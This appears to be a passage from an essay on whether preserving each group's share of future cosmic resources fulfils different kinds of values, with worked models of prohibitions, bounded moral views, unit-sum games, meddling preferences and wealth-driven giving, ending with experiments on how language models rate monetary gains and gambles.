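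At the talk, one questioner objected that a bad rival could have handicaps too. Carlsmith granted that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to choose the most dangerous rival from all possible values. A locust-like rival might never arise. But he thinks competition gradually pushes values in that direction. A group that comes to value growth for its own sake has some advantage over one that values growth only as a means, so competition could favour partly locust-like groups long before a pure one appears.

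Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values or limits on expansion and weapons. This frightens him too, because an authority strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere could become a tyranny or end growth and experiment. Restraint would also leave a civilisation vulnerable to any aliens who hadn't restrained themselves, though he guesses that none are within reach. And he doubts that a world of unrestrained competition would necessarily be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with such intelligence, they would be conscious too.

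## What happens to values about the state of the whole world?

If a group wants a universe without slavery, whether it gets what it wants depends on what other groups do with their resources, so its own share is the wrong measure of how well it does. It could get everything it wants with 1% of all resources if no other group kept slaves, and nothing it wants with 99% if one did. The same is true of most global-condition values, though they depend on other groups in different ways.

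In the table, $s_j$ is group $j$'s share, and $z_j$ is the fraction of all resources that group $j$ devotes to the thing in question.

| Type | Value | Something a group might want |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1 if $z_j \ge a$ for at least one group, otherwise 0 | Wild blue whales somewhere |
| Strict prohibition | 1 if every $z_j = 0$, otherwise 0 | No slavery anywhere |
| Proportional prohibition | $1 - \sum_j z_j$ | As little slavery as possible |
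| Total | $\sum_j s_j e_j$, where $e_j$ is how good group $j$'s use is per unit and 1 is the best | As much happiness as possible, whoever creates it |
| Average | $\sum_j n_j w_j / \sum_j n_j$, where group $j$ creates $n_j$ people with average wellbeing $w_j$ | The highest wellbeing per person |
| Equality | Wealth of the poorest person divided by wealth of the richest | Nobody much poorer than anyone else |
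| Rank | 1 if the group's own share is the largest, otherwise 0 | To be the richest group |

### Something somewhere, or nothing anywhere

A group that wants blue whales to exist somewhere can keep them itself if its share is at least $a$. Preserving that share then gives the group everything it wants, whatever other groups do. Other groups may also keep whales. If a hundred groups each have an independent 3% chance of keeping them for their own reasons, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. Even a group with no resources then has a fulfilment of 0.95. But if every group that wants whales leaves the work to the others, there may be no whales.

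Having many independent owners helps a group that wants something to exist, but hurts a group that wants something not to exist anywhere. Suppose each of the other owners has an independent 5% chance of keeping slaves.

| The group's share | Number of other owners | Chance that nobody keeps slaves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 95% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.6% |

The group's own share makes no difference. Spreading power widely protects satiable groups from losing everything, but it makes a strict prohibition much harder to maintain.

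A prohibition also has to last. If the chance that someone, somewhere, starts keeping slaves is one in a million each year, the chance that nobody does is about 37% over a million years and practically zero over a billion. A group that wants slavery never to exist fails permanently the first time anyone keeps a slave, whereas a group that wants whales to exist at some time needs to succeed only once.

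An empty universe contains no slaves, so extinction gives a group with only this value everything it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill use extinction as the zero point for measuring how well a group's values are fulfilled, which can't work for this group. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai pointed out that some people would want to kill everyone to eliminate suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have a competitive advantage, similar to that of reckless groups.

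### When violations add up

A proportional prohibition is much easier to fulfil. If a group holds 99% of all resources and never keeps slaves, the prohibition's fulfilment is at least 0.99, even if everyone else devotes everything to slavery. If there are a hundred other owners, each with a 5% chance of doing so, expected fulfilment is 0.9995, compared with 0.006 for the strict version. The group's own share matters again, because it can prevent violations wherever it controls the resources.

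Many moral views count both good and bad things, and how they combine them determines whether the views behave like a strict prohibition. On a bounded view that counts the two separately, a little bad can outweigh a great deal of good, as in the earlier example of one bad galaxy among 20. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more extreme case, in which a civilisation fills every reachable star but one star system's worth of it is bad. If one happy system would take the world at least halfway to the upper limit, and the view treats good and bad symmetrically, this civilisation achieves less than half of the possible value.

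If a group has a value of this kind that covers the whole universe, other groups' misdeeds do as much damage as its own mistakes. Even if the group holds 99% of all resources, the others still hold about $10^{20}$ stars, and one badly used star is enough to do such damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many people think the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good, in which case even less would be enough.

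A bounded view can instead subtract bad things from good ones before applying the limit. In the table, a group uses its whole share well and everyone else uses theirs equally badly. On both bounded views, extinction counts as 0, the limits are −1 and 1, and one galaxy is enough to get most of the way to either.

| The group's share | Strict prohibition | Proportional prohibition | Bounded, good and bad counted separately | Bounded, bad subtracted from good first |
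|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | About 0 | About −1 |
| 49% | 0 | 0.49 | About 0 | About −1 |
| 51% | 0 | 0.51 | About 0 | About 1 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.99 | About 0 | About 1 |

In the last column, almost everything depends on whether the group has a majority. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a flaw in the view. A million galaxies of good things and a million of bad ones would cancel out, leaving a world no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Someone could still hold this view, but they would care enormously about moving from 49% to 51% and hardly at all about moving from 51% to 99%.

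### Totals that include everyone's work

A group that wants as much happiness as possible gets some of it from other groups' projects and may lose some to them. Suppose it has 1% of all resources and uses them perfectly. One rival has 30% and creates happy lives that are a fifth as good, per unit of resources, as the best use. Another has 10% and causes suffering half as bad as the best use is good. The remaining 59% goes into paperclips, which are worth nothing to the group. Its fulfilment is

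$$0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.2 - 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

If the rival that causes suffering switched to making paperclips, the group's fulfilment would rise to 0.07. If the group doubled its share by taking resources from the paperclip maker, its fulfilment would rise only to 0.03. Share-preserving competition guarantees the first term in the sum, but the other two are larger.

Many people have values that include a total of this kind alongside more personal wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Its main example supposes that person $i$ has the value

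$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g$$

Here $x_i$ is what the person spends on basic needs and $y_i$ is what they spend on simulations of themselves. The last term contains $g$, everyone's total spending on something they all value a little, such as new civilisations of flourishing people.

Ten billion people divide $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. A dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to the spender's value, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds only five trillionths. Each person therefore spends $400 on basic needs, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared good, for a value of 260. If everyone spent $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good, each would have a value of 505. Everyone would prefer that outcome, but no one's share is enough to bring it about. Someone who kept buying simulations while everyone else funded the shared good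 would do better still, with a value of about 755.

### Averages, equality and rank

For someone who wants the highest average wellbeing, population matters more directly than resources. Suppose a group with 99% of all resources creates one billion people with a wellbeing of 100, while the group with the other 1% creates 99 billion people with a wellbeing of 1. The average is 1.99. MacAskill's Mr Utility Monster is a single being who receives all resources, so that the average grows with them. Creating such a being helps only a group that can stop others from creating people.

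A group that wants the highest total wellbeing may therefore badly damage one that wants the highest average wellbeing. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the ideal future for a believer in total wellbeing might contain vast numbers of beings who are each less well off, whereas a small population with very good lives could be preferable on critical-level views, where an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If each side fills its own share with its ideal population, the small population hardly affects the total, but the large one lowers the average and may count as a huge loss on a critical-level view.

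Equality is unusual because a group may promote it best by giving up resources. Suppose two equally large populations have 10% and 90% of all wealth, and each divides its wealth evenly among its members. The poorest person then has a ninth as much as the richest, and growth that preserves shares does not change this ratio. If the richer group wants equality, it can achieve this completely by giving 40 percentage points of its share to the poorer group. If only the poorer group wants equality, the fulfilment of that value, measured by the same ratio, stays at about 0.11.

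Rank is the only type of value in the table that preserved shares protect exactly. If a group has 30% and its rivals have 25%, 25% and 20%, it remains the richest however much the total grows or shrinks. But this requires the share to be guaranteed, not just preserved in expectation. If the group bets five percentage points of its share on a fair coin toss with one of the 25% rivals, its expected share is still 30%, but it has a 50% chance of losing first place. It also loses first place if the two 25% rivals merge. A preserved share of resources does not protect a group that wants to be first in something else, such as art or the happiness of its members.

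### Why copying a rival no longer works

The argument from copying fails for most of these values. Taylor's proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* assumes that the payoffs sum to one, so whatever the rival doesn't get must go to the majority.

Suppose 99 groups want slavery to exist nowhere, and one other group wants only to keep slaves on its own land. Each group's payoff is 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 otherwise, so the payoffs sum to 1 if that group keeps slaves and to 99 if it doesn't. The 99 groups can copy every move the slaveholders make to gather resources and still end up with 99% of the resources and a payoff of 0 each. Taylor's theorem still holds for resources, whose shares sum to one, but that guarantee no longer determines how well each group does.

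The proof needs the payoffs to add up to the same total whatever anyone does, but that total doesn't have to be one. As a comment under Taylor's post notes, subtracting $1/n$ from each of $n$ payoffs turns the contest into a zero-sum game. The total is fixed in a contest for first place because exactly one group can be the richest, if there are no ties. For the other types in the table, everyone can gain or lose at once.

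Wei Dai has since given a small game in which copying fails even though the two players can make the same moves. At most one of them can win. The outcomes are worth the following amounts:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

If A loses, it would therefore much prefer B's victory to a disaster, whereas B cares only about its own victory.

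At the first step, A can press a button, pass, or surrender and let B win. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices at the second step, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If B also passes, each player has a 50% chance of winning at the third step.

Game theorists solve such a game by starting at the end. If both players pass, B has an even chance of winning, worth 1.5 to it. At the second step, pressing gives B $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and surrendering gives it nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this at the first step and compare its own choices:

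| A's choice | What follows | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% chance that A wins, otherwise both lose | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pass | B presses: 60% chance that B wins, otherwise both lose | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

A surrenders. It could copy B's willingness to press, but that would be worse for A than surrendering. If A placed no value on B's victory, it would press and have a 60% chance of winning. Valuing that outcome reduces its chance to zero. A still gets two thirds of the value it would get from winning, so its fulfilment is 0.67 even though it controls nothing. Moving second wouldn't solve A's problem. If B had the button first, it would press immediately, because A would pass if given the chance, and A would get only 1.2.

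The result depends on how dangerous the button is. Suppose pressing succeeds with probability $p$ for both players. Below 50%, B would rather pass than press, so A passes too and each has an even chance of winning. Above two thirds, pressing is worth more than 2 to A, so A presses. A surrenders only when $p$ is between 50% and two thirds. The game shows that equal access to the same moves isn't enough to keep groups that care about the whole world level with groups that don't, but it doesn't prove that they always lose.

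### How close is the real contest to unit-sum?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai that the contest would be mostly unit-sum for people who care mainly about long-run resources, provided someone had almost completely solved AI alignment. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. His argument is reasonable for a group that wants only resources, but it doesn't apply to a group that wants slavery to exist nowhere.

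Wei Dai doubted it even for groups that want only resources, because they may destroy some in the race to acquire more. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they burn amounts $c_A$ and $c_B$ of what they own, player A ends with

$$(0.5 - c_A) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}$$

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing how much it burns, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. Each still has a 50% share, but together they have burned a quarter of the original total.

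The loss grows with the number of players. If $n$ players each own $1/n$ of the first galaxy, the same calculation gives a combined loss of $(n-1)/n$ of it. With a hundred players, they burn 99%. Each still controls 1% of what remains, but this is only about half of what it would have had without the burning. Competition can therefore halve a linear group's fulfilment even when it preserves the group's share.

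Greenblatt thinks this kind of waste is possible but unlikely. As he understands it, a tiny fraction of available resources could launch enormous numbers of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Wei Dai answered that a group might still gain by sending more ships, including armed escorts, though neither claimed to have settled the physics.

### Preferences about what others do with their share

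Christiano's list of exceptions includes "meddling preferences", which concern what other groups do with their parts of the universe. They are one reason he doubts that powerful groups will simply take a slice each and decide independently how to use it. Groups would have to bargain over such preferences, and a rival could exploit them by threatening to do what a group most wants to prevent. He has no strong view about how serious this would be.

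Economists had studied preferences of this kind long before. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from the idea that society should let people have pink walls even if most of their neighbours would prefer white, and let them sleep on their back or their belly even if a "nosey" majority disapproves.

Sen shows that even a very weak version of this principle can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that economists normally expect any reasonable idea of social welfare to satisfy the Pareto principle.

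In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, Lewd will choose to read it rather than leave it unread, and Prude will choose to leave it unread rather than read it. Lewd therefore ends up reading the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it.

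The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a version that is closer to a division of resources. Alice and Bob own neighbouring houses. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. They also hate each other, so each would accept the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. Left to themselves, Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green, although both would prefer that hers were red and his yellow. If they owned galaxies instead of houses, preserving their shares would produce the same result. The people who buy simulations instead of the shared good are in the same position, though the outcome they all prefer is generous, not spiteful. Julian Blau later proved that Sen's conflict arises only when people have preferences about what others do in their own domains.

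One response is to give such preferences no weight when groups divide resources. Suppose a homeowner gains 10 units of value from pink walls and a thousand neighbours lose 0.02 each. If society added up everyone's preferences, the neighbours' combined loss of 20 would outweigh the owner's gain, and the owner couldn't have pink walls. A group could also increase its influence over others by taking offence at more of what they do. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices. Another proposal, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, applies the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights and to the choices people make within that code, rather than to every outcome.

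However, ignoring every preference about other people's domains would also exclude much of ordinary morality. People who oppose torture also oppose it on other people's land. Forethought gives an end to factory farming as an example of what people may want for moral reasons, and nearly all of the animals belong to someone else. A strict prohibition on torture has the same formula as a strict prohibition on pink walls, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from what they prohibit.

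Torture, unlike pink walls, has a victim. Groups could agree that owning resources never includes a right to torture anyone, and could justify the rule by the victim's interests without giving any weight to outsiders' distress. They could then forbid torture everywhere and still leave pink walls to their owners. But they would have to agree on who can be a victim. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* lists attitudes to digital beings among the things a future society could get wrong. If one group believes that certain computer programs can suffer and its neighbour doesn't, the first may regard some of the neighbour's ordinary computing as torture. As long as each group has full control of its own share, the neighbour decides how to treat the programs it runs.

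## Which kind are the values that people and AI systems hold?

Total utilitarianism is linear, because twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives. Most other outlooks are harder to classify, since people can hold them in a satiable or a linear form. An environmentalist who wants to restore the Earth's wilderness needs only one planet. But Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who might think a future is good only if most of the reachable cosmos is kept as a nature preserve, and who would therefore see every settled galaxy as a loss.

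| Outlook | What someone who holds it might want | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | As much wellbeing as possible | Linear |
| Average utilitarianism | The highest wellbeing per person | Global-condition, but close to linear if enough other people exist |
| Egalitarianism | Nobody much worse off than anyone else | Global-condition, with the same exception |
| Common-sense morality | Free and happy lives for everyone, and no great suffering | Satiable in good things, sometimes close to a strict prohibition on bad ones |
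| Self-interest | A long and comfortable life | Usually satiable |
| Religion | A community that can live by its faith | Satiable, unless everyone has to share the faith |
| Environmentalism | A healthy Earth | Satiable, unless it extends to other planets |

Self-interest doesn't have to be satiable. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might like owning galaxies. Other desires are satiable for each person but not for a population. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of wanting to be richer than as many people as possible. This desire weakens as a person overtakes others and disappears once they are the richest, but if a million people have it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

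Religious aims vary in the same way. A monastery that wants to live by its own rule needs very little. Believers who want to build endless temples to their god have a linear value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that for believers who think everyone should follow the true faith, the world is already in a moral catastrophe. Giving the monastery more resources would do nothing to end that catastrophe.

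### Average and egalitarian views in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average utilitarianism, which seems clearly nonlinear, can lead to the same choices as a view that adds up the value of separate lives. This happens when the background population, meaning the people our choices don't affect, is large enough.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic of averages. If $N$ background people have an average wellbeing of $w_0$, and someone adds $n$ people with wellbeing $w$, the average rises by

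$$\frac{n(w - w_0)}{N + n}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the denominator hardly changes, so the gain is nearly proportional to $n$. For example, suppose the background population is $10^{15}$ people with an average wellbeing of 2. Adding a billion people with a wellbeing of 5 raises the average by 0.000003, and adding two billion raises it by 0.000006. Someone who wants the highest average would then behave like someone who holds a critical-level view with a critical level of 2. They would want to create as many good lives as they could, and could use every galaxy to do so.

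Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for various egalitarian views. With a large enough background, these views converge to prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off but still adds the benefits together.

They argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. That depends on how many people the future could contain. Bostrom and colleagues thought $10^{35}$ future lives possible. The human past is negligible compared with that number, so at that scale the result holds only if a vast number of beings exist elsewhere. If there are none, the average view remains a global-condition value that one group with a huge population can spoil for another.

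### Why a bound on the universe's value may not satiate

This background of distant civilisations also matters for people who think value has an upper limit. Bounded total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version applies the ceiling to the universe as a whole. That version may be almost linear over the part humanity can affect.

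For example, if the value of the universe is $1 - e^{-x/a}$, where $x$ is the number of galaxies filled with good things and $a$ is a trillion, and aliens have already filled a trillion galaxies, then the value is 0.632 before humanity adds anything. If people fill all 20 billion galaxies within reach, they add 0.00728. A group that fills 1% of them adds 0.0000736, which is 1.01% of that amount. Although the group believes value has an upper limit, a 1% share gives it almost exactly the same fraction of the achievable value as it would give a linear group.

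This argument is less general than it looks. The curve is nearly straight only if humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and a contribution that is small compared with what aliens have done may still be too large. For two bounded formulas, the table shows what fraction of humanity's greatest possible contribution a group achieves with a 1% share when aliens have filled a trillion galaxies.

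| | $1 - e^{-x/a}$ | $x/(x+a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ = a trillion galaxies | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| $a$ = 1 galaxy | Practically 1 | 0.0102 |

With the exponential formula and a small $a$, the group is still satiable. Each added galaxy reduces the slope by the same factor, no matter how many came before, so the first few galaxies provide nearly all of the remaining value. The same is true of the hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as an example of a bounded function. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion therefore holds only if aliens haven't nearly reached the limit or the curve approaches its limit slowly.

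The exception is odd, though, because anyone who held this view would have practically no reason to care what humanity does. After a trillion galaxies, only about $e^{-10^{12}}$ of value remains to be gained. All of these views also make the worth of present actions depend on how things went in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls absurd.

### Bounds on the difference humanity makes

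People who want an upper limit on value that a modest future can nearly reach can apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and on this kind of view, what happens inside the bubble matters in the same way however many other bubbles there are. The limit also has to be low, because with a high limit the view is linear in practice.

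A low limit still doesn't guarantee that the value is easy to fulfil, because much depends on how it treats bad things. Let $g$ be the amount of good in the future and $b$ the amount of bad, in units that would cancel one for one if value had no limits. Let $v$ be a bounded function with $v(0) = 0$. There are two ways to apply it:

$$\text{jointly: } v(g - b) \qquad\qquad \text{separately: } v(g) + v(-b)$$

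Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and nothing bad. They leave $v$ general. With $v(x) = 1 - e^{-x/3}$ for good things and the mirror image for bad ones, the results are:

| Future | Jointly | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The larger future is better, despite its flaw, if the limit applies to good and bad together. If it applies to each separately, the smaller and purer future is better, because the extra five units of good add little while the first unit of bad counts almost in full.

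At the scale of the reachable universe, separate limits on the value of good and bad things become extremely demanding. Assume that one happy star system provides half of the maximum value, so that $v(x) = 1 - 2^{-x}$ with $x$ in star systems. A civilisation that fills all $10^{22}$ stars gets almost the full value of 1 from the good ones. If $b$ systems are bad, it loses $1 - 2^{-b}$ and keeps $2^{-b}$. Each bad star system therefore halves the value of the whole future.

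| Bad star systems out of $10^{22}$ | Joint limit | Separate limits | Separate, no limit on bad things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | −4 |
| $10^{20}$ (1%) | 1 | Practically 0 | $-5 \times 10^{19}$ |

The row with one bad system corresponds to Moorhouse and MacAskill's case of a civilisation with a single flaw. They put the world's total wealth at $400 trillion, so one part in $10^{22}$ of that is four millionths of a cent.

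In the last column, each bad star system subtracts half a unit, and nothing limits the total loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more plausible than a lower limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports their view with an example in which the whole solar system will be filled with beings in excruciating pain. A technology might painlessly prevent this future, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the technology should be used only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if the original future is already close to a lower limit, the extra victims count for almost nothing, so even a 1% chance of success would justify the risk, which seems wrong.

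### Objections to the view that remains

That leaves the view that the difference humanity makes has a low limit, which applies to good and bad together. On this view many futures are nearly as good as possible, but Moorhouse and MacAskill raise several objections to it. One, already mentioned, is that a single happy solar system can change a universe whose good and bad are evenly balanced from worthless to mostly great.

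Another problem is that the view can imply that humanity should make the universe worse by any reasonable standard. Suppose aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and humanity has two options.

| | Aliens created 0 | Aliens created 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: humanity adds 10 either way | Total 10 | Total 20 |
| Option B: humanity adds 21 or 1 | Total 21 | Total 11 |

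Option A gives equal chances of a total of 10 or 20, while option B gives equal chances of 11 or 21. Philosophers say that B *stochastically dominates* A, because B is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. Anyone who cares about the total should therefore choose B. But someone who values humanity's own contribution by the formula $1 - e^{-x/5}$ gets 0.86 from A and an average of 0.58 from B, so they choose A.

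The view may also favour extinction. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, if a happy solar system is close to the upper limit and there is no lower limit, the worst possible future is more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad on average if the chance of the worst future were greater than one in $10^{22}$. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and probably do something even worse with it. A lower limit would remove the problem, but it would lead to the strange gamble with ten times as many victims.

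They conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible range of moral views is satiable. However, their argument is about which moral view is correct, so it is weaker evidence about which values people hold. A parent who wants their children to thrive isn't offering a theory of the universe's value, so it isn't a problem that the existence of happy alien children wouldn't affect this want. In a note to *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought grants that some people may in effect have a bounded value of this kind, on which things are about as good as they can get if they, their friends and their family live good lives and the future isn't terrible. It adds that readers of the essay probably don't think this way, and that most people's preferences may be too incomplete to fit any numerical function.

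### The case for a common-sense utopia

The strongest support for a satiable morality is an intuition about the happy society of a hundred billion people in the solar system. No possible future seems so good that one should give up a guarantee of this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports this intuition even though the paper is sceptical of bounded views. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe an "easygoing liberalism", the view that what matters is that people can live as they want. On this view, wealth and freedom are basically enough.

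The common-sense utopia also provides continuity by securing the lives of people who exist now and of those they love. Few of these people have plans that require a galaxy's resources. Someone can accept that more happy lives would be good and still deny that the number of those lives outweighs everything present people hope for.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a society can look ideal and still have a serious flaw that nobody in it notices. It might mistreat digital beings, for example, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, and only one in a thousand has a value above 0.48.

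Good futures look rare in the model partly because it draws every factor at random, as if nobody were trying to improve any of them. A group that controls its own share can correct the flaws it recognises there, but not its mistakes about its own values or flaws in other groups' shares, which it may also care about.

They also suspect that the intuition is an illusion created by our distance from utopia. People often think that one more achievement would make their life nearly perfect, then achieve it and find plenty more to want. The same might happen to a civilisation that reached its utopia. If people's standards rise whenever they meet them, their satiation level rises too, which counts against treating common-sense values as satiable.

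### Does wealth make satiable people act on linear values?

Even people whose wants are mostly satiable may spend nearly all of a very large fortune on something else. *Convergence and Compromise* describes their preferences with a *quasilinear* function:

$$U(x, y) = f(x) + y$$

Here $x$ is what they get for themselves, $f$ levels off, and $y$ is something they value linearly, such as helping others. While they are poor, another dollar is worth more to them if they spend it on $x$. Once they are rich enough, they spend every further dollar on $y$.

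If someone's $f$ is the natural logarithm of their own spending, and each $10 million they give away adds one unit of value, then a dollar spent on themselves adds more value than a dollar given away until their own spending reaches $10 million. They give away everything beyond that.

| Fortune | Own spending | Fraction given away |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 0% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
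| $1 billion | $10 million | 99% |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | 99.999% |

Forethought expects that in an economy run by advanced AI, the people who make the big decisions could be millions or billions of times richer than people today. On this argument, most cosmic resources would go towards satisfying whichever preferences level off most slowly as wealth grows. But those preferences could be selfish, such as a desire for shrines to oneself or for ever more years of life.

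Existing fortunes provide a rough test of the generous version, and they don't support it well. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, this yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away around $50 billion, or 6%. In the model above, someone with $5 billion would give away 99.8%. Forethought also finds very little correlation between people's wealth and the proportion they give, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative.

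The figure for billionaires' giving is an estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. Comparing their giving with their income also makes them look less generous than comparing it with their spending would, because they reinvest most of what they earn. Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20% to 50% of their spending.

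Several explanations fit the data. Billionaires may not yet be rich enough for their personal wants to level off, in which case the shift could still come with much greater wealth. They may be saving in order to give later. Or they may value wealth itself, or control over a company, almost linearly. This last explanation would contradict the prediction of generosity, but not the more general prediction that very rich people act on the preferences that level off most slowly.

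If the general prediction is right, a preserved share may fulfil much less of people's values than their present wants suggest. Suppose all of someone's satiable wants are worth 1 in total, and each galaxy used for their linear aim is worth a millionth. Even someone who cares this little about each galaxy would value 20 billion of them at 20,000, so with a 1% share their fulfilment would be about 0.01, almost the same as a purely linear group's. For 99.9% of their value to be satiable, as in an earlier example, a galaxy would have to be worth only one part in 20 trillion. Nobody's behaviour today shows whether they value a distant galaxy at more or less than that.

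Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in $N$ is altruistic when groups bargain over the future, altruists will make up about $10/N$ of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of everyone does. Forethought sees reasons for a higher number, since both great wealth and long reflection with the help of AI could make such preferences more common than they are now.

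### Evidence from human choices

Most direct evidence about how people value larger amounts comes from small stakes or hypothetical ones. In informal polls mentioned in *Beyond Existential Risk*, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Someone who valued years of happy life linearly would accept, since even a few extra centuries would make up for the risk. But the paper gives no numbers for these polls, and it notes that an aversion to dying could also explain the refusals.

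The paper also proposes a choice without risk. One option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life. The other is three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. The paper finds the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. This is some evidence of how much people value intensity, but little evidence of whether a thousand happy worlds are a thousand times as good as one.

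Research on perception suggests why individual wellbeing might level off. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some indication that the same is true of pleasant feelings. Even if it is, a moral view that values extra happy people can still be linear, like the view of the planner who could choose the population's size.

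Choices about money look closer to linear. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) cites a standard estimate that people value a gain of $x$ in proportion to $x^{0.88}$, so doubling a prize makes it 1.84 times as valuable. This formula was fitted to ordinary sums of money, and there is no reason to trust it at a scale of 20 billion galaxies. If it did apply there, a 1% share would give a fulfilment of only 0.017, and people would be almost as hard to satisfy as total utilitarians.

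How the question is asked also matters. Marks and Vollberg note that people's ratings tend to be less curved when they judge several outcomes side by side than when they judge each alone. This might weaken the intuition that a happy solar system is already close to the best possible future, since people usually form it by imagining that one society in detail. But MacAskill kept the intuition when he compared the society directly with one 20 times as large, though his comparison also involved a 90% risk of extinction.

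### Tests on AI systems

The same difference in presentation also affects language models' ratings. Marks and Vollberg asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They questioned each model repeatedly, usually 30 times per condition, treating each run as a separate participant. When the models saw one amount per prompt, all ten gave ratings that levelled off sharply as the amounts grew. For the nine models given the usual assistant training, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with 0.88 for humans. Doubling a prize therefore raised its rating by 1% to 29%.

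Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the amounts together in a single prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly linear. Repeating the experiment with stock prices gave similar results. Whether these two models look satiable or linear from their ratings therefore depends on the layout of the question.

The models' choices were closer to linear. Each could take a sure amount or a gamble over sums of the same size. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The other four were less consistent. GPT-4o mini, for example, took more than half of the unfavourable gambles. When the averages were equal, most models usually took the sure amount.

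The stakes in these choices are too small to distinguish a linear agent from a satiable one. If an agent had the bounded value $1 - e^{-x/a}$ with $a$ equal to £1 million, its value for a £12 prize would differ from a straight line by less than a thousandth of a percent. It would accept almost exactly the same gambles as a linear agent.

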